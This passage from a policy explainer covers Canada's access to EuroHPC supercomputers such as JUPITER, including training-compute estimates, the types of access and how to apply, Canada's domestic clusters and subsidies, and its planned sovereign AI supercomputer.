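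This ratio varies a lot between chips, so a machine's TOP500 rank can mislead. LUMI is more than twice as fast as MareNostrum 5 by the TOP500's measure, but at 16 bits LUMI, MareNostrum 5 and Leonardo have almost the same peak speed, despite having very different numbers of chips. MareNostrum 5 has the newest GPUs of the three, and Nvidia put much of its effort into low-precision arithmetic when designing them.

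The organisers of the TOP500 also publish results for a mixed-precision test, HPL-MxP, in which computers do most of the work in lower-precision arithmetic and then correct the answer. The test is closer to AI work than HPL is, but it still measures how fast computers solve equations. LineShine came only fourth in June 2026, with 7.92 exaFLOP/s, which TOP500 attributed to its use of ordinary processors without dedicated low-precision hardware. The American machine El Capitan, second on the main list, leads the mixed-precision list with 16.7 exaFLOP/s, more than nine times its HPL speed. JUPITER had been fourth in November 2025, ahead of a Japanese system with 3.3 exaFLOP/s.

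A larger problem is that the list is voluntary. As The Next Platform (2025) pointed out, many machines never appear on it because their owners don't submit results. A company has little reason to interrupt profitable work for a test its customers don't care about, and it may prefer not to reveal what it owns. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is the only system from a big American cloud company in the top ten. Yet Открытые системы cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that five such companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

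JUPITER ranks fifth in the world for 64-bit arithmetic among machines whose owners submitted results. This ranking gives almost no indication of its place among AI computers. TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems in November, the fewest ever, while companies were rapidly building AI data centres.

### What a month of JUPITER could train

The number of operations available for training is

chips × operations per second per chip × fraction of peak achieved × seconds.

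For the whole of JUPITER over 30 days, a reasonable estimate is

24,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 FLOPs.

The first two inputs are rounded up slightly. Using 23,536 chips at 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s gives 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the rounding makes little difference.

The fraction of peak is much less certain. GPUs never sustain their peak speed in training, because they have to wait for data from memory and from each other. Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 on up to 16,000 H100 GPUs, which have the same basic design as the GPUs in JUPITER. That makes 40% a fair assumption for a very experienced team. A team new to the machine might get 25%, which would reduce the month's total to about 1.6 × 10^25. But 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak speed, and some developers have used it for much of their training.

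Assuming thirty days of uninterrupted work is also optimistic. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of that training run, most of them due to faulty hardware, though it lost less than a tenth of the time to them.

What could someone train with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOPs? The rule that training takes 6 FLOPs per parameter per token has a simple explanation. To process a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum, which is 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. With N parameters and D tokens, then,

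6 × N × D = 2.5 × 10^25.

This leaves a choice between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Putting D = 20N into the equation gives

120 × N² = 2.5 × 10^25,

so N is about 460 billion parameters and D about 9 trillion tokens. Many developers now prefer a smaller model and more data, because a smaller model costs less to run afterwards. A model with 100 billion parameters could go through about 42 trillion tokens in the same month, if anyone had that much good text.

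Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. For these models, N in the formula is the number of parameters used per token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. JUPITER could in principle do seven such runs in a month.

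Running all of JUPITER for twelve days could take a training run past 10^25 FLOPs, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. But DeepSeek-V3 is two years old, and the leading developers have since advanced beyond it. JUPITER also has slightly fewer than 25,000 processors, a number the European Commission considered enough only for middle-range models.

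Nor will any one user have the whole of JUPITER for a month, since hundreds of research groups want time on it. GPU hours are a more realistic unit. At 40% of peak, one GPU hour on JUPITER provides

10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOPs.

An award of a million GPU hours, which would be large for a public supercomputer, provides 1.44 × 10^24 floating-point operations. That is enough to train a model with about 110 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter.

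Adapting an existing model takes far less computation than training one from scratch. Further training an open model of 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens of a company's own documents takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOPs, or about 300 GPU hours. Even if failed attempts use up most of the computing time, the project needs only a tiny fraction of JUPITER's capacity. This kind of work is a much more plausible use of the machine for a startup or a university laboratory than building a competitor to the leading models.

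### Models trained on the network so far

Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, won 2 million GPU hours on LUMI in an EU competition. It used the machine to train TildeOpen, which it released in September 2025. The model has 30 billion parameters and concentrates on European languages that the big commercial developers tend to neglect, such as Latvian and Lithuanian. Tilde trained it on about 2 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

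6 × 3 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12 = 3.6 × 10^23 FLOPs.

All of JUPITER, at 40% of peak, could do this in about ten hours.

At the 16-bit peak speed of LUMI's GPUs, the 2 million GPU hours awarded to Tilde would have provided 2.8 × 10^24 FLOPs, nearly eight times what the formula requires. Part of the gap exists because training normally runs below peak speed. Tilde presumably also used some of the time for trial runs and tests, which any new model needs. An applicant who assumes 40% of peak speed and a perfect first attempt will therefore request too few GPU hours.

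A second example is EuroLLM-22B, a 2025 model with 22 billion parameters that a group of European universities and companies trained on MareNostrum 5. Its training data, about 4 trillion tokens, covers all 24 official EU languages and some others. Training took roughly 5.3 × 10^23 FLOPs. At 40% of the GPUs' peak speed, that is about 370,000 GPU hours, or three and a half days on all of MareNostrum 5's GPUs.

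Both models are useful for translation and for public services in smaller languages. In a month, JUPITER could provide some 50 to 70 times as much compute as either model took to train. With no other users, LUMI alone could have provided more than ten times TildeOpen's training compute in 30 days. The models' size therefore depended more on how much computer time the developers could get than on what the computers could do, although the supply of good text is also a limit for a language like Latvian.

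### The quantum computers

EuroHPC had bought six quantum computers by June 2026. The sixth, SOL, is in Bologna next to Leonardo and cost €13 million, about a quarter as much as LISA. Politico's count of ten quantum computers probably includes machines from related projects or later orders.

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing 50 qubits exactly takes 2^50 numbers, about 10^15. At 16 bytes each, they would fill 18 petabytes, nearly all of JUPITER's flash storage, and every further qubit doubles the amount. SOL has at least 140 qubits. Because the amount of data grows so quickly, physicists hope to use quantum computers for problems that ordinary computers can't handle, though a large number of qubits does not by itself make a machine useful.

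SOL holds single atoms in place with lasers and for now works only in analogue mode. Its users arrange the atoms to behave like the system they want to study, such as a magnetic material, and then measure what happens. They cannot yet run an arbitrary sequence of logical steps, as they could on an ordinary computer. An upgrade in 2027 should add some of that ability. In June SOL was still being calibrated, and EuroHPC expected to open it to users by the autumn.

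None of this helps to train a language model, which requires some 10^23 or more simple multiplications and additions on trillions of words. Quantum computers are slow at taking in large amounts of data, and their operations are prone to error. EuroHPC says SOL will let researchers explore machine learning, physics and optimisation problems such as finding the best route or schedule. That may well be valuable to Canadians working on quantum algorithms, but anyone who needs compute for AI today will apply for GPUs.

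## How Canadian researchers and companies get computer time

EuroHPC membership lets Canadians apply for computing time, but it does not give Canada a block of hours to allocate itself. EuroHPC JU did not specify an amount of computing time when it announced Canada's accession.

EuroHPC sets time aside for some projects. In October 2026 its Governing Board endorsed giving computer time in 2027 and 2028 to Destination Earth, the digital model of the planet to which Canada will contribute, according to EuroHPC JU's register of decisions. Canadian scientists who work on that project may therefore benefit from these hours without having to compete for them, but everyone else has to apply through the calls.

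### Who is eligible, and who already was

For computers acquired after 2020, EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* gives the same rule as the regulation, under which a country's association with Horizon Europe is enough to make its users eligible. For older machines such as LUMI and Leonardo, EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* on AI Factories adds participating states to the countries that the regulation names, so Canadians apparently qualify for those machines because Canada joined EuroHPC. An FAQ is not a legal text, but this one suggests that EuroHPC sees no need for a special Board decision to give them access.

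In July 2026, the country list in the same FAQ included Tunisia and the Faroe Islands but not Canada, which had not yet joined. EuroHPC does not appear to have named Canada as eligible in any call since. In early December, EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) named no countries on its main page and left the eligibility rules to the attached documents.

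There is some further evidence that Canadians could apply for computer time before 30 October. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), a slide presentation from June of that year, both the industrial and the scientific AI calls were open to users in any country associated with Horizon Europe, with no exception for partial associations like Canada's. It is unclear whether any Canadian got time this way.

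Working through Europeans was a safer option. In a call for AI projects, EuroHPC JU (2024) required the principal investigator, who leads the application, to have an employment contract with the applying organisation that ran at least three months past the end of the award. A European colleague could meet that condition and presumably bring Canadians into the project. A Canadian company could apply through an EU subsidiary if it had one. Accession therefore removes an inconvenience for well-connected laboratories and larger companies, but it matters more to Canadians who have no European partner.

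### The types of access

EuroHPC has five main types of access for research and three for AI in industry. It measures research awards in node hours, where a node is one server. A GPU node on JUPITER or Leonardo has four GPUs, so one node hour equals four GPU hours. The award sizes below come from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), a presentation by IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre. Most of the waiting times come from EuroHPC's own calls.

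| Access type | Intended for | Size of award | Duration | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Testing how a program runs | 200–2,500 node hours | 2–3 months | 2–3 weeks |
| Development | Writing and tuning programs | 800–4,500 node hours | Up to 12 months | 2–3 weeks |
| AI for Science | Research that relies on AI models | 20,000–90,000 node hours | 6 months | Up to 1 month |
| Regular | Large research projects | 20,000–1.8 million node hours | 12 months | Up to 4 months |
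| Extreme Scale | The largest research projects | 100,000–3 million node hours | 12 months | Up to 6 months |
| Playground | Companies new to supercomputers | 5,000 GPU hours | 1–3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Companies with some experience | 10,000–50,000 GPU hours | 1–3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | 50,000–2.4 million GPU hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | 10 working days after a deadline |

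The upper limits for Regular and Extreme Scale awards include machines without GPUs, so they are higher than what an AI project can get. There is also a pilot scheme for the quantum computers, with monthly deadlines and awards in hours of quantum processor time, according to EuroHPC JU's call.

Canada joined EuroHPC too late for the last Regular and Extreme Scale deadlines of 2026, which IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* gives as 4 September and 19 October. One AI for Science deadline fell on the day of accession, at 10:00 Central European Time (5:00 a.m. in Montréal), and the next was 11 December.

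The Extreme Scale date matters most because that call is the main way for academic researchers to get large amounts of time on JUPITER, which the Canadian government singled out in its announcement. Successful applicants from the October round start on 1 April 2027, according to EuroHPC JU. If EuroHPC keeps the same calendar next year, a Canadian who applies in May 2027 will start in October, nearly a year after the summit. Companies don't have to wait as long because the Large Scale call has two deadlines a month.

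#### Prices and conditions

Computer time is free for researchers and for smaller companies working on AI innovation, while other industrial users pay for what they use, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. The EU generally defines smaller companies as those with fewer than 250 employees, so a company like Cohere would presumably have to pay unless it joined an EU-funded research project as a partner.

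An award covers only computer time and technical help, so applicants need other funding for staff and data. Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, a copy of the official call with commentary from an American grants database, puts the commercial value of 50,000 GPU hours at about $150,000, or $3 an hour.

Researchers generally have to make their results openly available. Under the industrial AI calls, companies usually only have to acknowledge EuroHPC in any related publications, help with events that publicise the work, and submit a report. None of these duties requires a company to release its model, but each call has its own terms, and a company that depends on secrecy should read them before uploading anything.

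### From application to final report

Applicants for a large research award normally ask for a small one first. EuroHPC JU (2025) offers Benchmark Access so that applicants can test their programs and use the results in a later proposal. The main thing to measure is scaling. A program that takes ten hours on 100 GPUs would ideally take five on 200. If it takes nine, most of the extra GPUs' time is wasted, and reviewers have good reason to refuse the larger number. According to a guide for physicists at the University of Stuttgart, an Extreme Scale application needs a "positive-looking benchmark report", and writing any proposal takes detailed knowledge of the program's algorithms and how well they run in parallel.

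In the 2024 AI call, applicants filled out an online form and submitted a document on the project's scope and plan. EuroHPC is replacing its application website, but according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*, the old one still accepts proposals during the change.

Technical experts first check that the program can run on the requested machine. Applications for Benchmark, Development, Playground and Fast Lane awards face no competitive review after that. Proposals for the more valuable awards also go to reviewers, who judge them on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on the quality of the plan. In Regular Access, a committee of scientists and engineers ranks the proposals and recommends which should get time (EuroHPC JU, 2025). A panel for industrial innovation assesses Large Scale proposals only on innovation and impact.

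Under AI for Science, reviewers apply the same three criteria as for other research, but EuroHPC then awards computer time in the order in which proposals arrived. A good proposal sent early can therefore get time ahead of a slightly better one sent on the last day.

Under the 2025 policy, EU-funded research projects applying to AI for Science skip the review and have priority, and Canadians can take part in many such projects through Horizon Europe. The equivalent privilege for companies goes to winners of certain awards from the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, a fund for startups. Canada's association with Horizon Europe does not cover Pillar III, which includes the Accelerator, so Canadian startups have to queue behind the European winners.

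Once a proposal succeeds, the computing centre sets up the accounts. In Slovenia, HPC Vega's *EuroHPC Access* requires new users to submit a signed data protection form and a public key, a file that lets the machine recognise the user's computer at login. Users then submit their programs to a queue, and scheduling software starts each one when enough nodes are free. They can do all of this from Canada. Regular Access users must send a final report within three months of finishing.

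### What an AI Factory offers beyond machine time

Supercomputers are hard to use for people who have only rented servers from a cloud company. *AI Factories: It's time to rethink the Cloud-HPC divide* (2025) explains that cloud providers sell ready-made services, while supercomputing centres typically give users direct access to the hardware and expect them to be experts in parallel programming. The paper calls retraining data analysts to that level unrealistic and recommends adding cloud-style services to the supercomputers.

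EuroHPC's AI Factories partly address this problem. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* advertises free support for startups and smaller companies from 19 AI Factories and 13 "Antennas", smaller centres attached to them. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists data facilities, programming help, training and a single point of contact among the services. Playground users get fairly basic help, such as with running a first program, while Fast Lane users get expert support from the AI Factory that hosts the machine. Researchers have a separate free service, EPICURE, whose engineers help them make their code run faster and on more nodes.

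AI Factories are setting up Data Labs, which connect users with organisations that hold data and with the EU's shared "data spaces" for particular sectors, according to a funding call published by CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. A Canadian company developing a medical AI model could in principle use a Data Lab to find European hospital data, but the hospitals would decide whether to share it with a company outside the EU.

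All this support is in Europe, at least five hours ahead of Toronto for most of the year. Some Antennas are in countries outside the EU, so Canada could perhaps host one, but nobody appears to have announced such a plan.

### A start-up with 50,000 GPU hours

Suppose that a company in Québec City with fifteen employees wants its own model for legal documents in French and English. It has chosen a size of 8 billion parameters, small enough to run cheaply afterwards, and has collected 1.5 trillion tokens of text. By the usual formula, training takes

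6 × 8 × 10^9 × 1.5 × 10^12 = 7.2 × 10^22 FLOPs.

With GPUs like JUPITER's, which reach about 10^15 FLOP/s, and 40% of peak speed, an award of 50,000 GPU hours provides

50,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 7.2 × 10^22 FLOPs.

That is exactly enough, and also the most that Fast Lane allows. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* also requires the company to use the hours within three months on a single machine. Over 90 days, that is about 23 GPUs running day and night. The company could instead use 96 GPUs for 22 days, if the queue allowed it.

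The company would do better to start with Playground. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) promises a decision within two working days, with no competitive selection. The 5,000 GPU hours would be enough to get the software working and train the model on a tenth of the text. The company could then apply for Fast Lane on a Monday and have an answer by Friday.

Low efficiency or a slower machine could easily upset this plan. A team that achieves 25% of peak speed gets through only about 940 billion tokens before its time runs out. The choice of machine matters because EuroHPC counts an hour on an old GPU the same as an hour on a new one. Leonardo's GPUs have less than a third of the speed of JUPITER's in 16-bit arithmetic, so the same 50,000 hours on Leonardo would cover fewer than 500 billion tokens, even at 40% of peak.

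The example also leaves no time for mistakes. Tilde, the Latvian company that trained its model on LUMI, had about three times the hours that one perfect run at 40% of peak would have needed. At that ratio, the company in Québec City should ask for about 150,000 GPU hours, which puts it in the Large Scale category. It would then have to persuade a panel that its project is innovative and wait ten working days after the next deadline, which is still very fast for public research funding.

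When the award ends, the company can keep its model but needs another computer to run it on.

### How contested the time is

EuroHPC publishes lists of the projects that win time, and the Board approves each selection in the larger calls. On 17 November 2026, EuroHPC announced that the Board had approved the proposals chosen in the eighth round of Extreme Scale Access. EuroHPC does not appear to publish the number of applications with these lists, so outsiders cannot calculate a reliable success rate for recent rounds. The evidence that competition is strong comes from the calls.

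EuroHPC warned in its Large Scale call, as Granted copied it in 2026, that MareNostrum 5 and the GPU part of LUMI were closed to new awards "due to exceptionally high demand". Because so many people apply for Benchmark and Development Access, EuroHPC now uses a monthly quota for them, first come, first served. An applicant who sends several proposals at once gets a second award only if hours are left over. The Development Access call covered JUPITER's GPUs in principle, but they were unavailable in May 2026, according to EuroHPC JU (2025).

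The quantities on offer are also small compared with the machines. For late 2025, IT4Innovations listed 527,040 hours on JUPITER's GPU module, apparently for one round of Regular Access. The unit must be node hours, since the figure is exactly 60 nodes running for a leap year:

60 × 8,784 = 527,040.

JUPITER has about 5,900 such nodes, so this was 1% of the machine. One project could request up to 220,000 node hours, and two requests of that size would have used more than four-fifths of the supply. On the GPU part of MareNostrum 5, a single project could have taken all the available time.

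EuroHPC divides its computer time among many uses. The EU has half of JUPITER's hours, or about 103 million GPU hours a year if the machine never stops. The 2025 policy capped industrial AI at 30% of EuroHPC's time and AI for science at 25%. If EuroHPC applied those limits to the EU's share of JUPITER alone, industrial AI would get up to 31 million GPU hours a year, enough for about 600 startups like the one in Québec City.

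Official maximum awards can also be larger than a project could actually use. The Large Scale call allows one project up to 4,644,864 GPU hours on MareNostrum 5 but makes only 339,000 available each month, roughly a tenth of what the machine's GPUs can supply. At that rate, supplying the full amount would take nearly 14 months, but awards last at most 12.

EuroHPC plans 15 new AI supercomputers and one major upgrade, and expects them to increase Europe's public AI computing capacity fivefold. In August 2026 the Board approved the winning bid for one of them, LUMI-AI. Until these machines open, Canadian applicants will mostly compete for the same hours as everyone else, and a startup that can use any available machine has a better chance of getting time than one that will only use JUPITER.

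### Privacy and security rules

Training a model on published text using a computer abroad raises few legal issues beyond those it raises at home, such as copyright. Using health records and other personal data is legally harder. Canada's federal privacy law for companies lets them send personal data abroad for processing but holds them responsible for protecting it, and Québec requires an assessment of the privacy risks first. A computing centre in Germany or Finland must also follow the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.

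Getting the data back can be more complicated than sending it. Personal data can move from the EU to Canada without extra safeguards only where Canada's federal privacy law for companies applies, because the European Commission recognises the protection under that law as adequate. Public universities and hospitals mostly come under provincial laws, so they would normally need special contract clauses with the computing centre. Their legal review may take much longer than EuroHPC's review of the application. Removing names and other identifying details before the transfer helps, but it may not be enough for genetic data or detailed medical histories.

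Security restrictions seem to be a bigger problem for research grants than for computer time. In one grant call reproduced by EU Funding Assistance, EuroHPC's Governing Board used a clause of the Horizon Europe law to restrict who could take part, to protect EU interests. EuroHPC lists no comparable limit on the main pages of its current calls for computer time, but the detailed terms could contain one.

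Export controls affect a few fields, such as some aerospace and encryption research, but will not affect most AI projects. Under Canadian law, sending controlled technical data to a foreign computer can count as an export even if only the sender opens it. The EU has a general licence that covers most exports of sensitive civilian technology to Canada.

### Moving data, and the proposed cable

The 1.5 trillion tokens in the start-up example take up about 6 terabytes. Sending them to Germany would take about 13 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, which many offices have. The finished model, at 16 bits per parameter, is 16 gigabytes and would take a couple of minutes to send back. Crossing the ocean adds a delay of a few hundredths of a second, which makes no difference to a training job that runs for weeks.

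Climate scientists, astronomers and hospitals with large image collections have much more data to move. A petabyte would take three months over the same connection, or nine days at ten gigabits per second. Universities can usually transfer data faster than an ordinary office because CANARIE, Canada's research network, connects to its European counterpart, GÉANT. Even so, it often makes sense to process such data where they are stored and send only a reduced version. Applicants have to request storage along with computing time and have a plan for removing their data when the award ends.

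Canada and the EU have proposed a new transatlantic cable to carry traffic between them more directly and securely. McLauchlan wrote that roughly 80% of Canada's internet traffic goes through the United States, citing the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The article appears to link to Andrew Clement's 2018 essay for the think tank on Canadian network sovereignty. If so, the figure is at least eight years old, and American cloud companies have opened more data centres in Canada since then. It is also unclear whether the figure covers all Canadian traffic or only traffic that leaves the country.

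Either way, the figure is a poor guide to the route a research dataset would take from Montréal to Jülich. At least one commercial cable already runs directly from Halifax to Ireland and Britain, and the research networks choose their own routes. Users can also encrypt their files to protect the contents on any route. A new cable would still be useful if others failed, or if a government wanted to be sure its traffic avoided American territory.

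So far the two sides have promised only to take the first steps towards a new ocean cable. McLauchlan reported no route, cost or completion date, and such cables generally take several years to plan and lay. Canadians who win time on European computers in 2027 will send their data over existing cables.

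## What Canada has at home and what it offers in return

Canada has public research computers, but all are far smaller than Europe's largest machines. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, a federally funded non-profit, pools university computers across the country and gives researchers time on them. Its five main clusters (groups of linked servers that work as one computer) are Fir, Trillium, Rorqual, Narval and Nibi.

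| Cluster | Location | GPUs | Measured speed at 64 bits (petaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | Simon Fraser University, British Columbia | 640 H100 | 20.0 |
| Trillium | University of Toronto | 252 H100 | 9.5 |
| Rorqual | Montréal | 324 H100 | 7.0 |
| Narval | Montréal | 636 A100 | 5.9 |

The speeds are TOP500's figures for the GPU sections, and the GPU counts for Rorqual and Narval are calculated from its core counts. Nibi, at the University of Waterloo, has another 288 H100s, bringing the total for the four newest clusters to about 1,500.

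JUPITER is 50 times as fast as Fir by the TOP500's measure and has 37 times as many GPUs.

Four of the five clusters date from 2025, when the Alliance replaced its ageing hardware. Mashchenko (2025) told users in *Migration webinar 2025* that the new clusters would have fewer GPUs than the old ones but about 3.5 times the GPU computing power. Fir fell from 78th in the TOP500 list in June 2025 to 105th a year later because others built faster machines. A computer owned by Telus, a Canadian telecommunications company, is slightly faster than Fir, at 22.7 petaFLOP/s.

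The Digital Research Alliance of Canada also has three clusters specifically for AI, which its *Technical documentation* names as Killarney, tamIA and Vulcan. They serve the communities around Canada's three national AI institutes: Vector in Toronto, Mila in Montréal and Amii in Edmonton.

Canadian researchers compete once a year for time on the main national clusters. According to Mila, one of the world's most prominent AI institutes, its allocation on the four newest clusters is equivalent to 328 H100s, more than a fifth of a small total. The largest award in EuroHPC's AI for Science call, 90,000 node hours over six months, is equivalent to running 82 of JUPITER's GPUs continuously for that period. A Canadian group that won such an award would have a quarter as much compute as Mila gets from the national clusters.

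### Subsidies for companies

Ottawa helps companies mainly by paying part of what commercial providers charge them for computing. The AI Compute Access Fund began with C$300 million and now has C$1 billion, according to Riehl (2026), in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access Fund*. It supports projects with compute costs between C$100,000 and C$5 million. Since 26 November 2026, it has covered up to 80% of the cost (previously 67%) if the provider is Canadian-owned, and up to 50% otherwise. Applicants must have fewer than 500 employees, and either revenue or a first large round of venture capital.

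Suppose the legal-AI start-up in Québec City needs 150,000 GPU hours and rents them at C$4 each, for a total of C$600,000. With the full subsidy, it pays C$120,000 to use a Canadian-owned provider or C$300,000 to use an American one. On a EuroHPC machine it would pay nothing, but it would first have to win an allocation of computing time.

The Canadian fund has been much slower than EuroHPC. Its first call closed at the end of July 2025, according to the *Program Guide* from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department. Ottawa announced the first 44 recipients in May 2026 and added 45 companies in November. The fund has now committed about C$118 million, an average of C$1.3 million each. The latest call is only for health and life sciences, so the Québec company would have to wait for another one.

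Subsidies don't help if providers have no computing capacity to sell. "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price," said Ali Asaria of the AI company Transformer Lab in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Josh Scott, 2026). Data centre developers need large advance orders to get bank financing, and they prefer established foreign customers to young Canadian companies that might not survive. In its November budget, the government promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts of domestic compute. It would use tools such as offtake agreements, which are commitments to buy a facility's output in advance.

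That is about 30 times JUPITER's power consumption. Canada's AI data centre capacity today is about 300 megawatts, according to a Boston Consulting Group estimate that Josh Scott cites. The target is for private construction over several years, and the government is still working out the details.

### The planned public supercomputer

To address the shortage of research computing, Ottawa plans to build a new national supercomputer under the AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (SCIP). It would serve university researchers and companies' research and development. In 2024, the government planned to hire a private firm to build and run it, The Logic reported at the time. Now only a non-profit or a post-secondary institution can lead a bid, though companies can join as partners.

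Bids closed on 1 June 2026. Under ISED's *Program guide*, officials first check that each bid is eligible and would leave Canadians in control of the machine. They then give 60% of the marks for technical execution, such as whether the bidder has secured GPUs and electricity. The other 40% is for the government's priorities: capacity, speed of delivery, room to grow, sovereignty and economic benefit. Canadian and foreign experts advise the officials.

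Simon Fraser and Queen's universities announced a joint design in March, and the Digital Research Alliance has also expressed interest, according to *Canada needs a builder for one of the world's most powerful supercomputers* (Hemmadi, 2026). At the summit, Evan Solomon told McLauchlan that the government would name the winner "early in the new year", and it does not appear to have named one sooner.

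The winner should offer significant service about 18 months after signing a funding agreement, which would be September 2028 if it signs in March 2027. This is the guide's target, and full capacity could come later. For nearly two years, Canadian researchers who need more than the existing clusters provide will have to use foreign or commercial systems.

#### Three budgets for one machine

Press reports have given different costs for the supercomputer, but these are successive budgets for the same project and should not be added together.

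| Amount | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| C$705 million, often rounded to C$700 million | 2024 | The supercomputer as first planned |
| C$925.6 million | November 2025 budget | The whole programme |
| About C$890 million | April 2026 call for bids | Building and running the machine over seven fiscal years |

The gap of about C$36 million between the last two figures presumably pays for administration and the separate organisation that will handle user support, training and allocation. The Logic was still using C$700 million and C$705 million in December 2025, a month after the budget had raised the total. Another C$700 million figure, this year's increase in the AI Compute Access Fund, is unrelated to the supercomputer.

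At 1.6 Canadian dollars to the euro, C$890 million is about €556 million, slightly more than JUPITER's budget of about €500 million. Canada could therefore afford a machine of roughly JUPITER's class and keep all of its computing time. Newer chips do more work per watt, but ISED warned bidders that GPU prices had risen significantly, and nobody outside the bidding teams knows how many GPUs the money will buy.

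### Does Canada have to share it?

In December 2025, while Canada was still considering the EU's invitation to join EuroHPC, Solomon said the new supercomputer was for Canadian research and development first (Osman, 2025, *Canada's supercomputer is for Canadian research and development first, says AI Minister*). Ten months later he was open to making it part of the European network. The two statements are compatible, since Canadians could have priority and Europeans could use some of the remaining computing time. "Part of the network" could also mean as little as a shared login system, with no European right to computing time.

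Neither side has published anything that commits Canada to sharing the machine. EuroHPC's regulation allows participating states to offer their computers but doesn't require them to. EuroHPC's principle is to allocate computing time according to financial contribution, and the EU is paying nothing towards the Canadian supercomputer. Europeans therefore have a weaker claim to it than they would to a machine in Germany or Spain.

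Canada's rules could make sharing awkward. ISED requires Canadian institutions, not foreign vendors or governments, to decide who can use the machine and for what. If Canada gave EuroHPC a block of hours to award in its usual way, a board on which Canada has about 1.3% of the votes would set the access rules for part of Canada's flagship sovereign computer. A Canadian body could avoid this by approving European applicants itself or by reserving time for joint projects with a Canadian partner. The activities ISED will fund include Canadians' participation in international projects.

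A firmer duty to share might first appear in the funding agreement with the winning bidder. Until then, Canada can use Europe's computers without having to offer time on its own. These terms look generous, but Canada also has to contribute money to EuroHPC, and the European governments that admitted it presumably expect something from its researchers and companies too.

### People, electricity and a model of the Earth

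Canada's AI researchers are probably its most valuable contribution. When Canada and Germany signed their digital agreement in December 2025, Karsten Wildberger, the German minister, spoke of "even more access to world-class talent", according to Osman and Hemmadi. EuroHPC membership makes it easier for a group at Mila, for example, to work with a European laboratory on the same machine, but it doesn't require such collaboration.

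Canada can also contribute to Destination Earth, the European Commission's digital model of the planet. The project is a heavy user of supercomputers because fine detail is so expensive. Many global climate models divide the atmosphere into columns about 100 kilometres wide. With columns 5 kilometres wide, a model has 400 times as many of them, and it must also advance in time steps about 20 times shorter to remain stable. The total amount of calculation is therefore

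400 × 20 = 8,000 times as great.

A finer model lets scientists represent storms and mountain valleys that a coarser one blurs. Canada has long experience in weather forecasting and a large Arctic region to observe, so its data and expertise could be useful, but the two governments have not said exactly what Canada will supply. Virkkunen called the project "one of Europe's most strategic data assets", which suggests that Europe also sees access to it as something valuable to offer Canada.

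Electricity and land are harder to count as contributions to EuroHPC. Canada has abundant hydroelectric power and a cold climate, which suit data centres, and Solomon wants more investment in them. In September 2026, 23 companies promised Ottawa that their data centres would not raise power prices or waste water (Hemmadi, 2026, *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits*). The signatories included the Canadian companies Bell and Cohere and the American companies Anthropic, Google and Meta. EuroHPC can't place its own supercomputers in Canada, so Europeans would benefit from Canadian electricity only through the new public machine or through private data centres, where they would compete with American companies for space.

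### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

The largest sum Canada announced at the summit was for Cohere, a company that sells AI models to businesses and governments. The federal government will invest up to C$1.6 billion, alongside the American chipmaker Nvidia, the Canadian telecommunications company Bell and the German retail group Schwarz, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise to stay Canadian* (Potter, 2026) reports that Cohere says the funding round could reach $7 billion, and that the federal money comes with a promise that the company will stay Canadian.

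Ottawa's investment in Cohere has a European side because Cohere is merging with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. Cohere announced the merger in April 2026 (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*), and McLauchlan describes it as effectively an acquisition. But Ottawa's stake is a commercial investment and gives EuroHPC nothing.

Would Cohere use EuroHPC's computers? It could, but they are unlikely to matter much to it. The largest award for an industrial AI project is 2.4 million GPU hours. On JUPITER's GPUs, at 40% of peak speed, that provides

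2.4 × 10^6 × 1.44 × 10^18 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOPs,

about what DeepSeek needed to train a leading model in 2024. At a commercial price of US$3 an hour, the award would be worth US$7.2 million, roughly a thousandth of the funding round. Nor could Cohere serve customers from a machine it had borrowed for a year at most.

Cohere also has other suppliers of computing power. Ottawa had already awarded the company C$240 million towards C$725 million of planned spending on a Canadian data centre. In June 2026, Cohere joined Bell and two other Canadian companies in a plan to build AI infrastructure in Canada, according to Digital Journal's *Bell, Cohere, and partners announce sovereign AI deal* (2026).

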